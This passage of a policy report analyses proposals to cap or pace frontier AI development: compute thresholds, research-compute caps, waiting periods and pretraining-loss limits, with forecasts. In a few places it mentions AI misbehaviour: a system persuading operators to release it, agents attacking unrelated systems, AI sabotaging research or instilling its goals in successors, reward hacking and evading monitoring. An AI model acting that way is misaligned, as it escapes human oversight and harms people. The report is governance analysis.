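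Opponents of the exemption argue that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. The treaty that Scher presents in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* is based partly on a similar premise, that superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, wherever it was developed. Governments would adopt the cap because nobody knows how to control AI above some level, opponents say, and that includes an international laboratory. If the laboratory can safely exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, powerful states will ask why their own scientists can't, so a total prohibition is easier to defend. Tight security at the laboratory would help against thieves, but it might not contain a system that could persuade its operators to let it out.

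MAGIC's defenders can answer that the consortium would use the same compute under different conditions. A company that stops to investigate a worrying result may lose its lead to a rival, while a monopoly can stop for a year. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, the consortium would start with systems about as capable as the best existing ones (GPT-4 in 2023) and try to build provably safe versions, rather than simply train the next larger model. It would expand slowly if it succeeded, and stop building and wait for new evidence if it failed. *Taking control* adds a system for shutting down training or withdrawing a model in an emergency, which governments would rehearse in regular drills.

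This answers the worries about haste and theft better than the worry about control. Nobody has proved a model of GPT-4's ability safe in any general sense. If the consortium kept to its own condition, it might never use the exemption, and the result would be close to a total ban, with the consortium still running a large research laboratory. If it accepted weaker evidence, the opponents' argument would apply in full. The scientists would be under some pressure to accept weaker evidence, since governments would have paid for the project and promised their citizens its benefits.

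An upper limit on the exempt project narrows the disagreement. Bilge's limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ is unconditional. The plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues also review, sets its limits by risk instead of compute. A joint laboratory could build systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, but nobody could go beyond an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Opponents could accept such a laboratory if they thought everything below its upper limit was fairly safe, but then they would probably ask why companies should have a lower limit.

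The consortium's research could also weaken the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to design safer systems that need less of the opaque, large-scale training used today. They warn that if it published a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, others could apply the method to their largest models to make them much more capable. They therefore propose vetting its research before sharing it with outside scientists, even those from member countries. Followers would learn far less from MAGIC than from Plan A's companies, which would have to publish nearly everything, but independent researchers trying to check MAGIC's safety claims would also learn far less.

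## Limits tied to the current frontier

A limit set as a fixed number goes out of date as the frontier moves, and regulators then have to agree on a new one. A *frontier-tied limit* depends on the largest or most capable model so far, so it moves without a new decision. Epoch AI sorts its data in this way, calling a model "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training compute at its release. That bar rises as developers train larger models.

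Kumar and Manning studied frontier-tied limits as reporting thresholds. In their example, a regulator notes the largest existing model, and any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of its compute has to meet extra reporting or transparency requirements. They asked how many models such a rule would cover, compared with a fixed threshold.

### Forecasting how many models each threshold covers

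Kumar and Manning started from Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, cost over $1 million to train, has more than a million monthly users, set a performance record or has clear historical importance. About 450 of the models have compute estimates. Kumar and Manning used the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models reach the database months late.

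Their forecast starts with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That is a weighted average of a 6.3-fold estimate from historical data and a 3.4-fold estimate from a forecast written for *AI 2027*, which they trusted more. They assume that 40 per cent of the total trains released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The largest run takes between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute.

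Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, a class of models ten times as large receives about ten times as much compute in total. Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore get about 90 per cent, and models in the next size class get about 9 per cent. The program draws models at random from each class until it has used up the compute. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median of those runs, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

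| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

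The first three rows are cumulative while the last counts only new models, which slightly exaggerates the contrast between them. But the number of new models above 10²⁵ also rises, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier stays at about 15. A narrower threshold, within a factor of about three of the largest run, covers six to eight models a year.

The forecast is least reliable for small models, many of which are missing from the database. When Kumar and Manning gave small models a larger share of the compute to correct for this, the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 rose from 165 to up to 359. They also tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent range. This is a weak test, because they had used the same years to build the method and the ranges are wide. For 2021, the method gave a median of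 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the actual number was 19.

The steady count near the frontier follows almost directly from their assumptions. An example in their appendix amounts to this formula:

N ≈ 0.9 / (0.32 × s) ≈ 2.8 / s

N is the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run, and s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. The 0.9 is these models' combined share of that compute, and 0.32 is their typical size relative to the largest run. If the largest run takes 5 per cent of the compute, there are about 56 such models, and if it takes half, there are five or six. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so the count stays flat if s has no trend, as Kumar and Manning assume.

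### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that it can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from around the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's median projections were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is almost exactly in line with them. Many of the 33 estimates are rough, though. For some models, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

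The forecast for 10²⁶ looks too high so far. Kumar and Manning expected seven models above that level by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026, but only two on the list have estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Since then, Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶. That is evidence from only one company, but neither forecast allowed for developers improving capability through better methods instead of larger runs.

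Epoch AI's forecast also differs slightly on the number of models near the frontier. It projects that the count will grow by 11 per cent a year to 11 models in 2030, with a plausible range of 3 to 56. The figure of 15 a year is therefore uncertain, but a frontier-tied threshold would probably give regulators a much steadier workload than a fixed one.

A steady workload helps a reporting office but doesn't by itself make the world safer. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so two years later, after the threshold has risen above it. Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if regulators learned that the models it covers pose little risk, or lower it as algorithms improve. A frontier-tied threshold rises with the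 frontier even if regulators have learned nothing new about the risk.

### Three ways to turn the threshold into a cap

A developer that crosses a reporting threshold can still train its model. If governments instead banned every training run that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, nobody could surpass that run, so the cap would stay fixed. There are at least three other ways to design a frontier-tied cap so that it moves.

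A *growth limit* bars every developer from using more than k times the compute of the largest training run so far. A *preserved gap* keeps followers' compute a set factor below the leader's. A *follower-set ceiling* bars every developer from using more compute than was used to train the best open-weight model. To compare them, suppose the leader's runs use 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower's use 10²⁵, and both want to quadruple their compute every year. Suppose also that the growth limit lets the record double each year, the preserved gap is a factor of ten, and the follower is the best open-weight developer.

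| Years | Follower's run under any of the three | Leader's run, growth limit | Leader's run, preserved gap | Leader's run, follower-set ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

For the first three years, the follower's runs are the same in every case, and the rules differ only in how they affect the leader.

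**Growth limit.** If the record may double each year, the follower catches up after 3.3 years, twice as long as under a fixed cap, and the two meet at 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. Better methods also raise effective compute, so at the ceiling it grows 6- to 12-fold a year, compared with 12- to 24-fold if the leader's compute grew fourfold. The rule needs a time period as well as a multiple, because a developer that could double the record at any time would reach about a thousand times the original compute in ten runs. The multiple (k) also has to suit the period. With a review every three months, a k of 1.5 allows fivefold growth a year, which is about the recent trend and so would not slow anyone down, while a k of 1.19 allows the record to double each year.

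A growth limit would also increase the number of models near the frontier. If total training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the largest run only doubles, the largest run's share halves each year. By the formula above, the number of models near the frontier would double each year, from 15 to about 30 and then 60. Under a fixed cap, it would quadruple each year. Developers would presumably find better uses for their chips than training hundreds of similar models. Still, the steady forecast of 14 to 16 models a year applies only while the largest run grows as fast as total compute.

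**Preserved gap.** This rule changes nothing in the table, because the leader grows as fast as it would without a cap and the follower wasn't going to catch up anyway. It affects only followers that grow faster than the leader, such as the state Finke imagines, which buys enough chips to reach the leaders in a single run. A tenfold gap in compute puts the follower 9 to 11 months behind, as in the earlier example.

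A regulator would also have to decide who the leader is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together, and it would be drastic to limit two of them to a tenth of the third's compute. If the rule instead exempted a group of leaders, such as Epoch AI's top five by compute, a sixth developer could join the group only by training at a scale the rule forbids.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the American export rule behind the country tiers, applied something like a preserved gap to chips. It gave approved data-centre companies from most countries a quota for each country they built in, rising from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, aimed to keep these clusters about twelve months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

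The Bureau fixed the quotas in advance, however, so the real gap depended on its forecast. The 2027 quota of 320,000 chips implies that it expected leading developers to need about that many in 2026. By September 2026, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Its owners need not use all of it for one training run, but the gap would probably have been wider than the Bureau intended.

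**Follower-set ceiling.** This rule would be another fixed cap if it applied to everyone, because open-weight developers couldn't exceed their own best model either. The ceiling rises only if developers who publish their parameters are exempt, as the table assumes. The leader then has to cut its training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and takes 1.7 years to get back to 10²⁶.

The wait would be shorter if the ceiling depended on capability. The best open-weight model trails the best public model by a factor of about two in effective compute, and its developers could close that gap in about three months at the growth rates above. They might take longer, because they would no longer have a better model to learn from.

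The exemption also lets the leader escape the ceiling by publishing its own best model. That would raise the ceiling for every closed developer. It would also make the model impossible to recall, even though the rule is meant to restrain dangerous AI.

### The export rule that moved with open-weight models

The closest official precedent for a follower-set limit was another part of the Diffusion Framework, though it didn't limit training. It required a licence to send abroad the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the Bureau would normally refuse licences for destinations outside a group of close partners.

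The Bureau required no licence for open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when they could download a stronger one.

The legal text turned this into a number of operations. Regulators would identify the most advanced published model, judged by a range of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to match it. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. The text adds that this number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the result as a scale that could "float upwards" with open-weight models.

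Suppose someone had published an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The threshold would have risen from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶. If methods then became three times as efficient, developers could have matched the model with 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁶. A second open-weight model with twice the effective compute of the first would then have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match, so the threshold still wouldn't have moved. It would have risen again only when open-weight models improved faster than published methods, which mostly means when the models' developers used more compute.

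In January 2025 the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold started at its minimum. Because the Trump administration dropped the Framework, regulators never had to make the calculation.

### When the leader pauses or hides a model

Suppose the leader in the example stops at 10²⁶ FLOP to study its latest model. The growth limit still lets followers train with up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The follower passes the leader after 1.7 years and reaches the ceiling after 2.2 years. Its new record then raises the ceiling for everyone, so the leader's pause does not stop others from scaling up.

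Under a preserved gap, the follower has to stay at 10²⁵ for as long as the leader pauses. The leader therefore loses much less by pausing, which is probably the best argument for the rule. But the rule also lets one company freeze its competitors, and that company might pause for commercial reasons, such as using its chips to serve customers. The freeze also doesn't stop the follower from benefiting from better methods, which would bring it to the leader's old level in 15 to 25 months.

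Under a ceiling set by followers, a pause by open-weight developers matters much more than a pause by the leader, which affects nobody else. If open-weight developers kept their best models private and charged for them, closed developers could not go beyond the level of the last published model.

Leading AI developers already have models that the public can't use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three that appear in charts Anthropic published this month. They date from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders know about these models only because Kaplan chose to publish the charts.

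Suppose the leader's best public model took 10²⁶ FLOP and it has secretly trained another using 2 × 10²⁶. Under a preserved gap, followers stay at 10²⁵, which is now a twentieth of the leader's compute. Under the growth limit, their ceiling stays at 2 × 10²⁶ when it should have risen to 4 × 10²⁶. In both cases the leader gains by hiding the larger run, so regulators would have to track training runs through data-centre records rather than product launches.

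A ceiling set by followers is less vulnerable to secrecy, because anyone can download the best open-weight model and test it. Inspectors still have to check that closed developers stay below the ceiling, but a hidden model doesn't change the ceiling.

### When compute is a poor guide to who is ahead

The largest training run does not necessarily produce the best model. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than a fifth of that compute.

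A growth limit that allowed the training compute record to double would set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, as high as the fixed ceilings in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, so it would hold back few developers for now. Developers could also raise the limit by wasting compute on purpose, since a bad model trained at the limit would raise it as much as a good one.

If the limit preserved a tenfold gap, xAI would be the leader on the public figures, and every other developer would have to stay below 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic would count as a follower even though it shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October, and it might have to train its next model with less compute than its last.

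A follower-set ceiling has the same weakness if regulators use the raw operation count, because the open-weight developer that used compute least efficiently would set the ceiling for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The Diffusion Framework avoided this problem by counting the compute a model would take with the best published methods, rather than the compute its developer used.

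Efficient training causes the opposite problem. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 4 took about 9 per cent more. Going by public figures, a rule that let the record grow by 10 per cent would not have stopped any training run between February 2025 and September 2026, although models improved a great deal in that time. Developers may have done larger runs in secret, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that much of the improvement didn't need them.

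Followers can also close the gap in capability while the gap in compute remains. A follower limited to a tenth of the leader's compute matches the leader if its methods are ten times as efficient. Such a large advantage would be hard to keep for long, since the leader can copy any methods that leak or are published.

The Framework's formula had a similar gap. Suppose the threshold had risen to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company had secret methods three times as efficient as the best published ones. The company could have trained just below the threshold and produced a closed model with about three times the effective compute of the best open-weight model. According to the Bureau's explanation, the rule exempted only closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, but the legal text would have exempted this stronger model too.

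Regulators could avoid these problems by tying the limit to measured capability, for example by banning models that score more than a set margin above the best existing model on a benchmark. But developers would then have to test each model repeatedly during training and stop when it reached the limit, and regulators would have to trust that the tests revealed the model's full capability.

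## Capping research compute, internal use or pretraining loss instead of training runs

Instead of limiting the size of training runs, many of the pacing proposals of 2026 limit how much of its computing power a company may spend on research, how soon it may use a new model to help build the next one, or how well its models may predict text.

Larger runs explain less of recent progress than they used to. OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The company's models improved in that time mainly through reinforcement learning and by learning to reason at length before answering. That reasoning takes extra compute at *inference*, when the finished model is run. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates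 AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given capability level.

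Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

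*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their capability.

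### A cap on the share of compute spent on research

Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. This includes experiments, producing data, training, and running AI systems that help with any of these. A project that improves both safety and capability counts towards the cap. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
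|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data goes into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap and add up to the 66 and 20 per cent given earlier. The actual proposal is stricter, with a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year setting up Plan A or a full shutdown.

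A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 15 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after 13 months and stays about 13 months behind where it would have been.

A cap at a fixed percentage therefore sets research back once, and growth then continues at the old rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. If total compute grows fourfold a year, regulators would have to halve the percentage allowed for research every year to get that effect, from 15% to 7.5% and then 3.75%. The model assumes that progress depends on compute for experiments and rules out an explosion driven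 by software alone, which is what Dean and Larsen worry about most.

How much the first cut slows research depends on who does the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute used for research. If C falls by a factor of 4.4 and labour stays the same, progress slows to about half its former speed. AIs that do research also run on the company's chips. If they did all the work and their number fell by the same factor, progress would slow to less than a quarter of its former speed. A research cap therefore slows progress more as companies automate their research.

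Tadepalli uses the formula to question a METR estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A company whose researchers become more productive has reason to give them more chips. After allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, which strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

Companies also need another use for the freed compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, most of it goes to serving customers. Lifland and colleagues had suggested in August that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves no more than 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide which projects were really about safety, because a company gains little from capabilities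 research that it has to publish.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra safety research should use compute taken from customers or from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, taking it from customers works almost as well, even though taking it from capabilities research also delays dangerous models and so gives safety researchers more time. Taking compute from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the chance by less than one percentage point more.

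These results depend heavily on how much safety a given amount of compute produces, which nobody has measured. They also assume that regulators may delay any capability only for a limited time. This assumption restricts what a slowdown can achieve in the model, and supporters of a long halt would reject it.

### What a research cap does to followers

Under a percentage cap, a company with more chips stays ahead. Suppose the leader has a million H100s and the follower has 100,000. If both spend 66 per cent of their compute on capabilities research and both grow their compute fourfold a year, the leader will continue to have ten times as much research compute as the follower.

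| Rule | Leader's research compute now (H100s) | Follower's now | Leader's after a year | Follower's after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 660,000 | 66,000 | 2,640,000 | 264,000 |
| 15% for both | 150,000 | 15,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| 15% for the leader only | 150,000 | 66,000 | 600,000 | 264,000 |
| At most 150,000 H100s each | 150,000 | 66,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

If both companies may use 15 per cent of their compute for research, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage, but if both may use up to 150,000 H100s, the follower catches up in about seven months. An absolute limit on research compute therefore has the same effect on followers as a fixed ceiling on training runs.

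The third rule is the most likely at first, since American regulators can bind American companies long before China agrees to any limits. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could adopt such a rule alone and stay ahead, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than being a few months ahead in research. If American companies spent only 15 per cent of their compute on research and Chinese companies spent 66 per cent, the United States would still have twice as much research compute.

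Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If three American companies each had a third of the country's compute, each could use about two thirds as much compute for research as a single Chinese project with all of China's chips. The American lead would then depend on the three companies sharing what they learn.

Followers also slow down when the leader does. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. So a cap on American companies would slow Chinese ones to some extent, even if China's government never agreed to it.

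### Making a new model wait

A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement directly. A company may train a new model, and perhaps sell access to it, but must wait a set time before using it to make future models more capable.

| Proposal | Length of the wait | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Perhaps 9 months | Suggested for US regulation |
| Amodei, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days at first | Suggested for US law |
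| Anthropic, November 2026 | 14 days | Adopted voluntarily, as an experiment |

Lifland and colleagues want the wait partly to slow research. It would also delay the point at which an AI system can sabotage research or train the next model to share its own goals. Amodei's version covers models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and an expert agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

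According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic's own wait covers only models that advance the frontier, and its safety and security staff can use a new model immediately. The company has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could erase a large part of any lead Anthropic has.

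Fourteen days is much less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI will slip out of human control after six more generations of Claude and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the waits would add up to only 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can continue to work with the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days costs

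delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 9 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

The near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic comes from all the company's AI systems together, so the gain from one new model is presumably smaller. If that gain were 1.2 times, Anthropic would lose 14 days in total over Häggström's six generations. The nine-month wait would be more effective than the table shows, because several models would appear during the wait and the newest would be far ahead of the one researchers could use.

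By the same formula, a waiting period matters most when new models greatly speed up research. If a new model made research a hundred times as fast, the company would lose almost the entire 14 days with every generation. A short wait therefore has little effect today but could have a large one during an intelligence explosion.

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do. Amodei argues that a leading company has the most influence over the others' safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could also set an example from second place.

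A waiting period that binds every company keeps them in the same order, because each does its research with its own older models, and the follower's are weaker than the leader's. The alternative is a *freeze*, which bars everyone from doing AI research with a model above a fixed level of capability. Followers can reach that level too, and then their research tools are as good as the leader's.

Amodei's wait would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. With a 90-day wait, their researchers would be using models about as good as the best open-weight model, which is 93 days behind the best public one. With a nine-month wait, they would be using models clearly worse than the best one anyone can download. A follower exempt from the rule could then do its research with a better model than the leader was allowed to use. The leader would still have more chips, but a long wait is hard to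 defend if it applies only to the leader.

If the developer releases its new model immediately and only its own researchers have to wait, a rival could buy access and use the model to improve its own models. A uniform wait, which also bars customers from using the model for AI research, would prevent this.

### Research caps compared with waiting periods

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who both work on the AI Futures Project's proposals, consider research compute caps about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, who prefers restrictions on a company's internal use of its models. Politics aside, they would combine a cap with a wait or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait or freeze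 has more long-term benefits. If one were much easier to pass, they would support that one.

The estimates above are consistent with this. At today's level of automation, a cap of 15 per cent might cut the speed of software progress to half or less, while a 90-day wait delays each generation by about two weeks. The wait's effect grows to match the cap's as models contribute more to research.

If a cap on research compute or a waiting period before using a new model lapsed, progress would speed up abruptly. A company that had been under the cap could switch chips from customers back to research, and one that had been waiting could start using a strong model it had already trained.

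Both also need much the same inspections. To confirm that no one is using a new model for research, an auditor has to know what the company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore recommends starting with audited reports of how companies use their compute, whichever limit comes later.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

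In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Under this staged cap, developers would not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

A pretrained model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average surprise at the tokens that actually follow:

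loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token when predicting it. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* expresses the same measure on another scale, as e raised to the loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and 0.68 to about 2.0.

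Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a limit at 0.70 would bind soon. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

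Limiting pretraining loss has a large advantage over limiting compute. Better pretraining methods directly lower loss, so a loss limit can stay fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. The limit therefore caps effective compute in pretraining, and enforcing it doesn't require estimating algorithmic efficiency.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

The weakness is in the word "pretraining". Pachocki himself listed four problems: developers' figures are hard to compare, a loss value doesn't tell anyone which abilities a model has, nobody knows how low loss can go, and it misses progress made after pretraining. Kaplan's reply in December concentrates on the last of these. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the numbers, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

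| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points because OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, yet they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

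He also warns that a loss limit would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A badly designed reinforcement learning task can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Finally, he objects that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model.

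These examples are all from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving and reinforcement learning was new. Pretraining has improved quickly since February 2026, so a loss limit would now constrain an important source of progress. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. These models could then probably build still smarter systems despite the limit.

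Larsen and colleagues still support loss limits as a start, though they prefer other pacing proposals. They expect developers could add limits on later training once a common standard existed. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A common loss limit lets followers catch up sooner than a fixed compute cap does. In the earlier example, the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needed 1.7 years to reach a fixed compute cap. Under a loss limit, better methods also bring it closer to the limit, so it would reach the leader's loss in nine to eleven months.

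The leader's own research may shorten that further. A company at the limit still has reason to look for better pretraining methods, so that it is ready when the limit rises. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods can leak or be stolen, which could help other developers catch up. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

The leader can still pull ahead through reinforcement learning and inference, where its extra chips are an advantage, so followers could match its pretrained models but still be behind in finished ones.

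The result also depends on whether every company faces the same limit. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. Without one, each company could only promise not to improve on its own best loss, and a follower that made that promise would have to keep a worse pretrained model than the leader's.

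## Who adjusts the limits: formulas, expert bodies, regulators or bargaining

Almost every limit described so far has to change at some point. A law or treaty can set a formula for the changes, or it can leave them to a body of experts, a regulator with powers delegated by a legislature, or governments that negotiate each change. No government has a compute cap yet, so the examples come from draft agreements and from laws that set thresholds.

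### Writing the rate into the law

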